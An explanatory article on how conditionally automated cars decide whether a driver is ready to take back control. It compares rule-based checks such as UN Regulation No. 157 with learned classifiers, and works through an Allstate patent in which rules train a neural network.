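# Learned and rule-based systems for deciding when a driver can take back control from an automated car

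## The decision to give control back to a driver

A car with conditional automation drives itself on certain roads and in certain conditions, and relies on a person in the driving seat to take over when those conditions end. Before the car releases the steering, its software must determine whether that person can drive safely in the next few seconds. If not, the car has to slow down and stop by itself. Engineers can base this decision on fixed rules, such as "eyes open and hands on the wheel", train a classifier to make it, or combine the two. A classifier is a program that learns to sort situations into "driver" and "car" from examples already labelled with an answer. A set of rules often supplies those answers, and the trained system may then do better than the rules or just repeat their mistakes.

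The industry grades automation on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout, even when the system allows hands off the wheel. At Level 3, the driver may look away, for example to write a message or work on a laptop, but must respond when the car signals that a human is needed. A Reuters report from early 2026, carried by TimesLIVE, put almost every system then on the market at Level 2, including the one Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving.

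### One drive, from cruising to a blocked lane

Suppose a Level 3 car is cruising on a motorway at 120 km/h, about 33 metres per second, while the driver plays a game on a phone. A lorry has broken down in the lane 500 metres ahead, and the next lane is too full for the car to move over. The car has reached one of its limits. (The figures in this example are invented, though the speeds are ordinary ones.)

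The car now issues a takeover request, which may be a chime, a light and perhaps a shaking seat. UN vehicle regulations call this signal a transition demand. In a takeover, the human driver resumes control from the automated system. The time budget is the time between the request and the moment when the driver must be in control. If the budget is ten seconds and the car holds its speed, it travels 333 metres in that time and is then 167 metres from the lorry. Firm braking, at 4 metres per second squared, stops the car in 139 metres, so it can wait the full ten seconds and still stop 28 metres short of the lorry.

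In those ten seconds the driver has to look up, put the phone down, find the wheel and pedals, and work out why the car has requested a takeover. A driver monitoring system tracks the driver's response, using cameras and other sensors to estimate gaze, eye closure and posture. If nobody takes over, the car carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which usually means slowing down and stopping. Rinnovabili's *Auto a guida autonoma* reports that, under the new Chinese rules, a car whose driver has not responded within ten seconds may not simply switch its system off. It must change lanes if it can do so safely, pull over out of traffic and stop with its hazard lights on.

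If the sensors detect the lorry at only 250 metres, the car has 111 metres, or 3.3 seconds, before it must start to brake. It cannot give the driver ten seconds at full speed, so it must either brake during the takeover request or require a takeover faster than many people could manage. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who works on the regulation of automated driving, told Reuters that a car must keep driving for at least six seconds after the warning, and probably for much longer. At this speed, the car travels 200 metres in six seconds.

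At Level 2, the same lorry would not require a handover decision, at least on paper, because the driver was responsible all along. The monitoring system would only have to warn a driver who looked away. At Level 3, the system has to make several decisions within the same ten seconds. If the driver seems to be asleep, it must decide whether to sound an alert or begin stopping the car at once. If a hand lands on the wheel after four seconds while the driver's eyes are still on the phone, it must decide whether that counts as a takeover. It must also decide when to stop waiting for the driver.

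### The decision as a comparison of harms

The car should give control to the driver only if doing so has a lower expected harm than either continuing to drive itself or stopping. Expected harm is the severity of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all outcomes.

A simple version treats the driver as either ready or not. Readiness is the driver's ability to take over safely in the present situation within the time budget, so it belongs to the driver and the road together. Someone who could comfortably resume an empty straight in eight seconds may be quite unready to steer around a lorry in four. Let *p* be the probability that the driver is ready, given everything the sensors have picked up. The condition for giving control is then

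*p* × H(ready) + (1 − *p*) × H(unready) < H(car)

where H(ready) and H(unready) are the expected harms of a takeover by a ready and an unready driver, and H(car) is the expected harm if the car keeps control. Here are some invented values, in arbitrary units, for a car whose best alternative is to stop:

| | Driver is ready | Driver is not ready |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver gets control** | 1 | 100 (unsafe takeover) |
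| **Car keeps control and stops** | 10 (needless refusal) | 10 |

An unsafe takeover is the error of giving control to a driver who cannot handle the situation. A needless refusal is the error of withholding control from a driver who could have handled it. The second error costs something too, because a car standing in a motorway lane is a hazard to whoever comes up behind it. Solving the condition for *p* gives a threshold:

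*p* > (H(unready) − H(car)) / (H(unready) − H(ready)) = (100 − 10) / (100 − 1) ≈ 0.91

With these values, the car should hand over control only when the driver is at least 91% likely to be ready. This threshold depends heavily on how dangerous it is to stop. On a fast road with no hard shoulder, where the loss from stopping might be 30 units instead of 10, the threshold falls to 71%. In a slow traffic jam, where the loss might be 2 units, it rises to 99%.

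An example with 1,000 takeover requests, in which 900 drivers are ready and 100 are not, shows how the threshold affects the two errors. A classifier gives each driver a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of *p*, and the car hands over control if the score clears the threshold. The last two columns show the total harm from the errors, beyond any harm that perfect decisions would have caused.

| Threshold | Unsafe takeovers | Needless refusals | Added harm if stopping costs 10 | Added harm if stopping costs 30 |
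|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 40 | 20 | 3,780 | 3,380 |
| 0.70 | 24 | 44 | 2,556 | 2,956 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 100 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| 0.98 | 2 | 292 | 2,808 | 8,608 |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 prevents 14 unsafe takeovers and causes 56 more needless refusals. That trade-off is worthwhile only where stopping is fairly safe, so one fixed threshold will be wrong for some roads, even with an excellent classifier. Fixed rules have the same problem, though it is less obvious. A rule that the driver must have looked at the road for two seconds also sets a threshold, and it applies everywhere unless an engineer writes in exceptions.

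Changing the threshold in this table never reduces both errors at once. To reduce both, the car needs scores that separate ready from unready drivers more cleanly, which is the most obvious improvement that learning from data could bring. A high score also has to mean that the driver is probably ready. Suppose the classifier gives 0.95 to every driver who faces forward with open eyes, including those who woke up three seconds ago. At a threshold of 0.90, the car will hand control to the drivers who just woke up, and a threshold high enough to prevent this would also refuse alert drivers with the same score. Rules have a blind spot when they consistently give the wrong answer in a particular kind of situation. A classifier can have one too, especially if it learned from rules with the same blind spot.

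The threshold also depends on which harms are counted. An April 2026 S&P Global analysis of the car market assumes that the manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 system is driving. The Reuters report treats this as less settled, citing a law-journal article that found the question unclear in the United States. If liability passes back to the driver at the takeover, a company that counted only the harm it would have to pay for would set its threshold too low, because it would leave out crashes just after a takeover. None of this reporting shows a company doing so, but the incentive is a reason for regulators not to leave the threshold entirely to the manufacturer.

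Some critics would rather eliminate the decision. Smith thinks it makes more sense to offer Level 4, at which the car never needs a human within its permitted conditions, on a wide enough range of roads to be useful. This would make H(car) so small that a takeover is almost never worth the risk. The Chinese requirement already pushes carmakers towards Level 4 because, according to Rinnovabili, a car that can change lanes, pull over and park without help needs backup hardware and decision-making close to that level. But while stopping on a motorway remains dangerous, an alert driver is often the better choice, so someone still has to work out when to give the driver control.

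### Where learning can enter

The decision rests on a chain of three tasks, and an engineer can use a trained model for any of them.

*Perceiving the driver* means turning camera images into facts such as where the eyes point, how far the eyelids have closed and whether the hands are free. A car can use learned perception and still decide by fixed rules. Toyota's first driver monitor, in 2006, used an infrared camera on the steering column to track the driver's face. It followed a fixed rule that if the driver was not paying attention to the road and the car detected a danger ahead, the system gave a warning and then braked. An engineer could replace the face-tracking software with a modern neural network, which learns its own features from many labelled images, without changing that rule.

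*Predicting the takeover* means estimating how many seconds the driver will need to take back control, or how well the driver will steer and brake afterwards. A model might estimate 7 seconds from the driver's gaze record, whether the driver is holding a phone, and the density of traffic. A fixed rule can then compare that estimate, plus a safety margin, with the time budget.

*Making the decision* means choosing whether to alert the driver, wait, brake, or release the controls. Engineers can train this step too, for instance by running a program through many simulated drives and penalizing each bad outcome until it settles on a policy, which maps situations to actions. The harms in the table above then appear only implicitly, in the penalties.

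A claim that a car "uses AI to check whether the driver is ready" could refer to any of these tasks, and evidence about one does not carry over to the others. A camera system may find the direction of gaze correctly 99 times in 100, but its output may still go to a rule that wrongly treats gaze as proof of readiness. Cars also commonly combine learned and rule-based systems for other functions. Ford's next hands-free system pairs a learned driving model with rule-based algorithms that run in parallel as safeguards, according to UA.News' *Ford to introduce hands-free driver-assistance system for Fathom electric pickup next year*. That arrangement is for the driving itself, but a similar one could be used for the handover.

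Whichever task an engineer chooses to train, the examples need labels. A label is the answer attached to a training example, here usually "driver" or "car", or "good" or "bad" takeover. It can come from four places:

- Rules can produce it automatically, in which case they act as a teacher and the classifier as their student.
- Measured outcomes can supply it, for example whether the driver left the lane or braked too late after taking over; this is an outcome label.
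- Human raters can watch recordings and judge how ready the driver looked or how well the takeover went.
- The drivers themselves can report how ready they felt.

General Motors collects at least two of these kinds of data. *From ‘Hands-Free’ to ‘Eyes-Off’* (Associated Press, 2026) describes tests at the company's technical centre in Michigan, where hundreds of volunteers have sat in a real car inside a 360-degree simulator while staff recorded their gaze, heart rate and sweating. Staff interrupt the volunteers while they are absorbed in the phone game Candy Crush and measure how many seconds they need to take full control. Afterwards they ask the volunteers how they felt and whether they understood the system. The article says the tests evaluate drivers and designs and does not mention training a classifier, but the times could serve as outcome labels and the answers as self-reports. These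 may disagree, since a driver can feel in control and still drift out of the lane. Maureen August, a senior manager in GM's research division, said the company wants the alert to come early enough for drivers to take over effectively, and also wants them to leave the car in control when it is driving adequately. Taking over in that situation is a related mistake, because letting the car continue would have been the least harmful course.

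### Level 3 cars in late 2026

Few drivers can buy a car that has to make this decision, and the German manufacturers that sold the early ones are pulling back. S&P Global reported in April that BMW was dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series, and expected Mercedes-Benz to do the same with the S-Class and EQS, because of high costs, weak demand and narrow operating limits. Mercedes has turned to supervised driving, for which it announced a German approval on 20 November, according to CNA's *Mercedes gets German approval for assisted point-to-point driving* (2026). Ford and GM are aiming for eyes-off systems in 2028, though the system Ford plans for 2027 still keeps the driver in charge. China's industry ministry approved two Level 3 models for sale in December 2025, according to UA.News' *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system* (2026). A Changan may drive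 itself at up to 50 km/h on certain expressways in Chongqing, and a BAIC Arcfox at up to 80 km/h on three routes in Beijing. The Associated Press overlooked these cars when it wrote in October that no passenger car with eyes-off technology was in production, though that may be fair for America. A second batch of Chinese approvals is in progress, and Volkswagen hopes to deliver its first Level 3 functions in China in the second half of 2027, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026). On 2 December 2026 BYD announced a test-only permit for speeds up to 120 km/h, the speed of the car in the example above. A senior BYD executive said in October that commercial Level 3 cars could come in 2028, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026).

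## Fixed rules for driver availability in vehicle regulations

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is the clearest public example of rule-based handover logic. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which are Level 3 systems for motorways and similar roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. In a country that applies the regulation, a carmaker must prove that its system complies before the authorities approve the car. A technical service, which is a test body that works for those authorities, examines the car and the maker's documents.

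The regulation lets engineers choose how to build the driver monitor, but it specifies what the monitor must detect, how long the car may wait for the driver, and what the car must do if the driver does not respond.

### Availability and attentiveness

While the car drives itself, it must keep checking that a driver is available to take over. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened and show signs of being able to respond. The regulation gives examples of criteria: use of a control that only the driver operates, blinking, eye closure, and conscious movement of the head or body. At least two criteria must each have indicated an available driver within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise the car must treat the driver as unavailable and immediately give a distinctive warning. It must give the same warning if its sensors can monitor fewer than two criteria, for example because dark glasses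 hide the eyes.

Availability is a low bar. A driver who is watching a film can meet it, as Level 3 intends. A second test, for attentiveness, applies when the driver takes hold of the wheel after a transition demand (the UN's term for a takeover request). The driver passes if at least one of these holds:

- the driver's gaze is primarily on the road ahead;
- the driver is looking at the rear-view mirrors;
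- the driver's head movement is primarily directed towards the driving task.

A manufacturer may use other criteria if they are equally safe. In either case, it must declare how the car confirms that the criteria are met and provide supporting documents.

Leaving aside technical failures, the logic comes down to a short procedure:

1. If the driver has been out of the seat for more than one second, or has unbuckled the belt, go to step 3.
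2. If fewer than two criteria have indicated an available driver in the last 30 seconds, warn the driver. If the warning has run for 15 seconds without a suitable response, go to step 3.
3. Issue a transition demand and keep driving. Switch off any film or game on the car's own screens. Within 4 seconds, make the demand more urgent and add a signal that the driver can feel.
4. Give the driver control if the driver holds the wheel and passes the attentiveness test. Also give control if the driver presses the off switch, overrides the system by steering, or holds the wheel and overrides it with a pedal.
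5. If the driver has done none of these things, start the minimal risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the transition demand began.

The car also goes to step 3 when it reaches one of its limits. When a limit is known in advance, such as the motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before that point if nobody takes over. When a limit is unexpected, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, the car must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem.

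Step 4 strictly requires attentiveness only when the driver takes hold of the wheel and does nothing more. A driver who holds the wheel and brakes harder than the car is braking gets control regardless of where he or she is looking. The steering force and duration that count as an override must vary with attentiveness, among other things, so an inattentive driver presumably has to turn the wheel harder. One argument for this leniency is that the driver may have seen a danger that the car has missed. The regulation limits the risk by letting the car weaken or ignore an input that would itself cause an imminent collision.

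### A driver who falls asleep at 120 km/h

Suppose a driver has been watching a film on the dashboard screen and nods off. Her car monitors blinking and head movement and waits the full 30 seconds before it warns her, the longest wait that the regulation permits. It accepts her gaze as being on the road after one second. (That last figure is invented, since the regulation leaves it to the maker.)

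| Time | Driver | Car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Blinks and moves her head for the last time | Counts her as available |
| 30 s | Asleep | Starts the warning, having detected neither sign for 30 seconds |
| 45 s | Asleep | Issues the transition demand and switches off the film |
| 49 s | Asleep | Makes the demand more urgent and shakes the seat |
| 50 s | Wakes up | Keeps driving |
| 51 s | Grabs the wheel while looking down for her glasses | Keeps control, because she fails the attentiveness test |
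| 52 s | Looks up at the road | Begins to confirm her gaze |
| 53 s | Is still looking at the road | Gives her control |

If she had stayed asleep, the car could have begun its minimal risk manoeuvre 55 seconds after she fell asleep. It would have turned on the hazard lights and slowed down, aiming to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. Braking at that limit, it would have stopped at about 63 seconds, nearly two kilometres from where she fell asleep.

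The car is in charge for the whole two kilometres with a sleeping driver and has to handle whatever happens. A stricter manufacturer could shorten the wait, because the system may treat the driver as unavailable at any time. The situation at 53 seconds is more doubtful, because every condition for a takeover is satisfied when the driver has been awake for only three seconds.

The procedure also puts pressure on the driver to take over. During the 15-second warning, she could have given a suitable response and carried on watching the film. Once the transition demand has begun, the car can end it only by giving up control or starting to stop. If the car has just found her asleep, she therefore has to drive or let it stop, possibly in a live lane. After a stop like this, she has to restart the car before she can switch the system on again.

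In step 5, the car must wait at least ten seconds for the driver to respond, and it must still deal with any obstacle during that time. An approved system must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle by itself, at any speed at which it operates, and it may slow down during the transition demand. These rules cover the harder version of the lorry example, in which the sensors detect the lorry at only 250 metres. If the car starts braking three seconds later, at 4 metres per second squared, it has slowed to 19 km/h when the driver's ten seconds end, and it stops 11 metres short of the lorry. A car that starts braking later may have to brake at more than 5 metres per second squared, which the regulation classes as an emergency manoeuvre. The system may then delay the handover until the danger of a collision has passed.

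### What sensors could detect when the talks began

The criteria partly reflect what carmakers could measure, not only what makes a driver fit to take over. Governments negotiate these rules at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), where a working group on automatic steering discussed in January 2016 how a car should check that its driver was still available. The session notes in UNECE's *Proposals concerning driver availability* (2016) show delegates scaling back what they wanted to fit the technology. CLEPA, the association of European parts suppliers, told them that no eye recognition system was available for a high-volume car. The British delegate thought that the problem of sleeping drivers could not be solved yet. Sweden still wanted a definite requirement and asked for studies with sleeping drivers.

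The German co-chair then proposed a compromise. The car would check that someone was in the seat or had a belt on, and that the driver had done something in the last 15 minutes, even just adjusting the air conditioning. Sweden accepted the principle but wanted five minutes, and the Dutch delegate also found 15 too long. The suppliers and the carmakers' association, OICA, both called it a good compromise. A car could detect such actions without a camera, but a driver could fall asleep within 15 minutes of the last one.

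These earlier talks concerned less capable systems that left the driver responsible, so they do not explain the exact wording of Regulation 157. The first version, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), already contained the 30-second window and the two criteria, and it listed blinking and eye closure among the examples. In five years, the longest permitted gap between signs of driver activity had fallen from a proposed 15 minutes to 30 seconds. Better cameras probably made this possible, but another reason was that a driver who may look away for a whole journey needs closer monitoring than one who is supposed to be steering.

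The 2021 version of the regulation capped the speed at 60 km/h, while the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h with the same availability test. In the 45 seconds between the last sign of an available driver and the latest permitted transition demand, a car covers 750 metres at the old limit and 1,625 metres at the new one. The regulators also required any car that exceeds 60 km/h to be able to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre, so that it can reach a hard shoulder where there is one. This requirement reduces H(car) in the harm comparison above.

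That is a reasonable order of priorities, since a better way of stopping helps with every driver, including those whom the test misjudges.

### The rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two texts on automated driving in general, including cars that never need a driver. One is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries such as the United States can write into their own law. The other, Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in roughly a month, but No. 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. Under a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, the member countries have six months to object, and the regulation fails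 if more than a fifth of them do.

The new texts call the person who must take over the fallback user. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a summary by a company that sells vehicle-security software, outlines the duties. Before it transfers control, the system must verify that the fallback user is ready. If there is no fallback user, or the user does not respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", a safe and controlled state. "Ready" is a stricter requirement than "available", but its effect depends largely on how a manufacturer has to prove readiness.

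The maker mostly has to make its own argument that the system is safe. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the central document, the safety case, as a structured set of claims, arguments and supporting evidence. For the handover, a maker might claim that its car rarely gives control to an unready driver, argue that its monitor recognises the main kinds of unreadiness, and supply trials with sleepy and distracted volunteers as evidence. Auditors also examine how the maker manages safety, and the maker must report what happens on the road after the cars go on sale. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the World Forum in March that the drafts relied more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the minutes in UNECE's *Information on the amendments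 introduced in the draft* (2026).

No. 185 keeps at least one criterion of the older kind, which refers to the user's gaze at "the driving task relevant area". The drafting group had to define that area. A proposal from Britain, Canada, the Netherlands and the European Transport Safety Council, summarised in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), divides it into the windscreen, the side windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display. Depending on the system and the driving situation, a look at one zone may be enough, or the user may need to look at several. The zones are part of a guidance document, which creates no new obligations, but they do take the situation on the road into account when testing the driver, unlike the gaze criteria of Regulation 157.

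The drafters had trouble deciding how much evidence to ask for in a safety case. UNECE (2026) summarises papers from their spring session, including two European Commission proposals. One would have makers test with people who resemble the expected users, not only with engineers, and encourages makers to explain, with calculations, how many participants they chose. The other, on tests of the fallback response, removes references to user numbers and statistical methods from the guidance. An assessor could receive one safety case based on tests of 30 alert volunteers and another based on tests of 3,000 people in all conditions, and would have to decide how much that difference matters.

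China's standard, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027 and requires every Level 3 system to monitor the driver's ability to take over, according to the Beijing Business Today report *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026). Inspectors check whether the company can manage safety and whether its safety file is complete and robust. An outside test body then runs confirmatory trials on tracks, on roads and in simulation. The newspaper report doesn't mention a list of driver criteria like the one in Regulation 157. However, UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that China's delegate told a UN working party in January that the national rules built on the global draft and added more detailed provisions. The ten-second limit in the Chinese rules on an unresponsive driver is a conventional fixed threshold.

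Both sets of rules therefore rely on the manufacturer's documentation and on confirmatory checks, while keeping some fixed requirements. Regulation 157 already lets a manufacturer propose an "equally safe" criterion, but a safety case allows it to replace the whole list of criteria with a trained classifier that estimates readiness directly. According to AUTOCRYPT's summary, the global regulation prescribes no specific technology. The manufacturer would have to show in which situations its classifier fails, and how often, which is harder than showing that a warning starts after 30 seconds.

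### What fixed rules do well

Outsiders can inspect a short list of rules. A lawyer or safety campaigner can read the procedure above, object that 30 seconds is too long, and propose 20. Nobody could arrive at a similar objection by reading the several million numerical weights in a neural network.

Rules are also easy to test. When a driver has just received a transition demand and has touched neither pedal, the handover logic depends on a few yes-or-no facts. Suppose there are five: whether the driver is in the seat, has the belt on, counts as available, holds the wheel and counts as attentive. A technical service can test all 32 combinations and time the warnings with a stopwatch. A classifier that works from camera images has too many possible inputs to test them all, so its testers have to use a sample, which may miss difficult cases.

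A fixed rule always gives the same answer for the same facts, which helps after a crash. The 2021 UNECE text requires a data recorder that logs each transition demand and its cause: a planned event, an unplanned one, an unavailable driver, an empty seat or open belt, or a system failure. An investigator can compare the log with the rule to check whether the car did what it should have. If a classifier judged the driver instead, the recorder could store its score, such as 0.93, but the investigator would still not know why the score was so high. Because rules are consistent, they also suit formal verification, which is mathematical proof that software meets a stated condition, and are an easy source of labels for training data.

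These advantages apply only to the rule's logic. To apply the criterion of "conscious head or body movement", a car has to distinguish a deliberate nod from the lolling head of a sleeping driver, and the regulation does not specify how. The software that makes this distinction may well be a trained model, which is harder to inspect than the rule.

### Where fixed rules go wrong

Even with perfect sensors, a rule can use only the facts its authors put into it. A typical failure of a gaze rule is to pass a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else. Suppose he has just had bad news by phone. When the transition demand sounds, he puts a hand on the wheel and stares ahead, still thinking about the call. He passes the attentiveness test as easily as a driver who has noticed a lorry ahead and is planning how to get round it.

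Fixed gaze rules can also pass drivers who divide their attention. A European Commission review of distraction measures found that drivers commonly glance back and forth between driving and the distraction. One measure it identified is the share of a minute during which the gaze falls within 8 degrees of the centre of the road. A driver who repeatedly looks at the road for two seconds and at a phone for one would score up to 67%. If "primarily looking at the road ahead" means more than half the time, she passes. A car that requires only one second of gaze at the road would hand over control during her first glance up, just before she looks down again.

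The sleeper in the table shows how a good average can hide a blind spot. Take 1,000 drivers who hold the wheel and look at the road after a transition demand, again with invented numbers:

| | Drivers | Ready | Share ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Awake all along** | 980 | 960 | 98% |
| **Woken by the alarm** | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| **All** | 1,000 | 970 | 97% |

Overall, the rule's 97% is above the 91% threshold from the earlier example. For the 20 drivers who have just woken up, however, the expected harm is 1,010 units if the car gives them control and 200 if it stops. A safety case that reported only the 97% would not reveal this, and neither would a test with volunteers who had all slept well.

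The attentiveness criteria also leave out the road, although a driver's readiness partly depends on it. Regulation 157 includes a general duty to give the driver enough time for a safe transition, but the manufacturer has to devise the procedure for meeting it. The ten-second minimum stays the same however difficult the situation is.

Rules can also refuse control needlessly. Before moving around an obstacle, a careful driver looks out of the side window at the next lane. Because she is looking at neither the road ahead nor a mirror, she would have to qualify under Regulation 157 through her head movement. If she moved only her eyes, the car might refuse to give her control even though she was looking where she should. The 2026 guidance fixes this by counting the side windows, but it also counts the instrument display, which a driver can study without noticing the lorry.

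An engineer can write an exception for a blind spot in the rules, but only after learning of it. A driver whose eyes were closed within the last minute might have to watch the road for five seconds before getting control, which would have kept the sleeper in the table from driving at 53 seconds. Other exceptions could require a look at the mirrors in dense traffic or a longer wait after a phone call. Each is sensible but adds another fact to check. Five more yes-or-no facts would increase the number of combinations from 32 to 1,024, and some of them will contain unintended conflicts. For example, the sleeper may need to look steadily at the road for five seconds while the traffic rule requires her to look away from it.

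## A patented design in which rules train a neural network

A patent owned by the American insurer Allstate proposes automating much of the work of finding blind spots and writing exceptions for them. *Safe hand-off between human driver and autonomous driving system* (Aragon and Madigan, 2024) describes a set of rules that chooses between the driver and the car, a neural network that learns from those choices, and a third program that corrects the network when a choice turns out badly. The US patent office granted it as number 11,940,790 on 26 March 2024.

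The patent proposes a system but does not show that anyone built it, and it reports no experiment or error rates. American law allows this. According to the USPTO notice *Properly Presenting Prophetic and Working Examples in a Patent Application* (2021), inventors may describe results they only predict, without guaranteeing that a predicted example works, as long as a skilled person could carry out the invention from the description. Applicants should use the past tense only for work they have actually done, and Aragon and Madigan write almost everything with "may". Because the patent reports no results, the numbers in the examples below are invented, except where the text credits them to the inventors.

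NewsRx's *Patent Issued for Safe hand-off between human driver and autonomous driving system* (2024) reprints the inventors' background statement, which points out that when something unexpected happens, an automated car may pull over and stop by default instead of handing control to a person in the driving seat who could have dealt with it. To avoid such stops without causing unsafe takeovers, the car needs a good deal of information about that person.

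### A model of one particular driver

The car first records how its driver drives. It can recognise the person by the key, an entry code, a fingerprint or a camera image, and its sensors log speed, heading and position in the lane. From this log, the software estimates what the driver prefers. It uses a reward function, which is a formula that scores each possible action in each situation. The inventors' example has three parts:

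reward = *w*₁ × speed feature + *w*₂ × heading feature + *w*₃ × lane feature

Each feature turns one aspect of driving into a number. The speed feature, for example, is proportional to the speed limit minus the car's speed. Each weight, *w*, represents how much this driver cares about that aspect, and in which direction. A weight close to zero means the driver hardly cares. A negative weight on the speed feature means the driver likes to drive fast, because driving below the limit lowers the score.

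The software starts with a guess at the weights. After each action it observes, it adjusts them to make that action more probable under the formula. Suppose the limit is 30 metres per second and the driver could settle at either 28 or 25. The speed feature is 2 in the first case and 5 in the second, so a weight of −0.5 gives rewards of −1 and −2.5. One common method, which the patent does not prescribe, makes the probability of each option proportional to *e* raised to the power of its reward. The driver then has an 82% probability of choosing 28. If she chooses it, the software might change the weight to −0.6, which raises the probability to 86%. After many such steps, the weights should describe her style fairly well.

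The next step uses reinforcement learning, a family of methods for finding the actions that earn the most reward over time, to turn the weights into a policy. Here, the policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. To predict the driver's path, the software takes her most probable action, calculates where the car would be a moment later, and repeats the process from there. It can also pick actions at random according to their probabilities and run the prediction many times to produce a range of possible paths.

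Knowing that someone prefers to drive near the speed limit does little to predict how they cope with trouble, so Aragon and Madigan add two networks for skills. The first predicts reaction time in seconds from the positions and speeds of the surrounding vehicles, the latest changes in these, and the driver's attentiveness. The second rates what the inventors call negotiation skills, meaning how the driver handles a conflict with another road user, such as whether she makes room for a merging car or speeds up to keep it out. This network learns from past conflicts, each labeled with the level of risk that developed in the 10 or 20 seconds afterwards, so the design relies on measured outcomes even before any rule has produced a label.

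The patent doesn't describe a way to estimate the driver's attentiveness while the car drives itself. The inventors say that several methods exist for estimating attentiveness, but they describe only one, which measures how long the driver takes to adjust her speed after the vehicle in front changes speed. This works while she is driving, but when the car drives itself, the delay shows how quickly the automated system responds, and she could be asleep. A driver monitoring system could track her attentiveness instead, but the patent mentions a camera image of the driver only as a way to identify her.

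Even a good record of ordinary driving may not reliably predict what happens just after a takeover. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) makes the general point that a driver's mental state changes rapidly in the first three seconds, so conditions then often differ from those in a model's training data. A model that stays fixed may therefore be unreliable when the driver responds unusually or a new hazard appears.

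Aragon and Madigan want a similar profile of the automated system, partly because its sensors can deteriorate and its software may change. They take the method from another patent application, *Processing System for Evaluating Autonomous Vehicle Control Systems Through Continuous Learning* (2021), which groups a system's driving patterns by context and checks for signs of declining performance. If the car learns which conditions usually come before its failures, it can request a takeover earlier and give the driver a longer time budget.

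### The rules that make the first decisions

Both profiles go into what the patent calls the guard sub-system, or guard for short. In the version that matters here, it is a fixed set of rules written in advance. When something unexpected happens, such as another vehicle entering the lane, the guard works through four steps:

1. It takes the predicted paths of the driver and the automated system, and predicts where nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians will go.
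2. It scores the collision risk of each path. The closer the car would come to something else, the higher the risk.
3. It adjusts the score for the driver's skills. Fast reactions lower the risk, while a reaction time that would bring the car too close to another vehicle can rule out a handover altogether.
4. It chooses the driver or the car.

This comes closer to comparing harms than the attentiveness test in UN Regulation No. 157 does, because it considers the traffic and what the car could do instead. But the result depends on predictions, and those for other vehicles are the least reliable because, as the inventors admit, the car may have tracked them for only a short time.

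Distance is also a crude measure of potential harm. Overtaking a lorry with 1.5 metres between the two vehicles is routine, but following it at that distance on a motorway is an emergency. The patent gives no formula to distinguish the two cases.

The legal claims are broader than this procedure. Claim 1 covers a car that gives the driver control when her predicted path passes a safety threshold. It does not require a neural network or a check on whether the car would do better. Claim 5 adds the network, claim 6 adds the labels made by rules, and claim 7 adds the correction of those labels.

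Aragon and Madigan also sort events by the time left before the situation becomes unsafe:

| Time left | What the car does | Inventors' examples |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 seconds, or already too late | Keeps control, slows down, pulls over and stops, while possibly signalling the driver to take over | A pedestrian jumps into the road; critical sensors fail at once |
| 3 to 30 seconds | Hands over if the driver is skilled enough for the time available; otherwise pulls over and stops | An accident immediately ahead; the map is unavailable |
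| Over 30 seconds | Lets the driver's skill influence the handover; pulls over and stops if it is too low | A traffic jam or a dangerous object further ahead |

The inventors call these limits examples, based on how long people typically need to regain control, but they cite no measurements. The lower limit of three seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels 100 metres, is half the minimum of six seconds that Bryant Walker Smith named. The middle band is so wide that nearly everything in it depends on the skill estimate, since a driver who would do well with 25 seconds may be unable to take over in four.

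The patent describes the handover only briefly. The car passes control to the driver and alerts her with a sound, a light or a vibration. The patent does not require a test of her attentiveness at this point, as Regulation 157 does. A manufacturer could add such a test before the guard's decision without changing the rest of the design.

### How the network replaces its teacher

The system labels each situation "driver" or "car" according to the guard's choice. The inputs are the states of the car and its neighbours, all the predicted paths, and the ratings for reaction time and negotiation. When the system has collected enough examples, it trains a deep neural network on them. It could instead train a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that finds the boundary with the widest margin between two groups of examples. The trained classifier then makes the decision instead of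 the guard. Aragon and Madigan do not say how many examples are enough.

They also describe a version based on long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of neural network for sequences. This version would learn to recognise the chain of events that leads to a failure by the driver or the automated system, whereas the basic network makes one decision about one situation.

Labels from the guard take almost no effort to produce, because they require only predictions. In principle, the guard could label one situation per second, or 3,600 in an hour's drive, without any handover. But if the network only copied these labels, it would at best reproduce the guard's decisions.

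The validation sub-system, or validator, could make the network better. After every decision, the validator measures how close the car came to other vehicles and obstacles. If the actual risk contradicts the guard's choice, the validator produces a different label, and the system retrains the network with it. The network's choices can then differ from the guard's in that kind of situation, though the guard's rules may stay the same.

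A single bad result could be due to chance, such as another driver swerving, so the validator groups situations with similar states and predicted paths into clusters. For each cluster, it calculates the average difference between the risk the guard predicted and the risk the validator measured, then marks the clusters with the largest differences. If the predicted and measured risks disagree again in a marked cluster, the system retrains the network.

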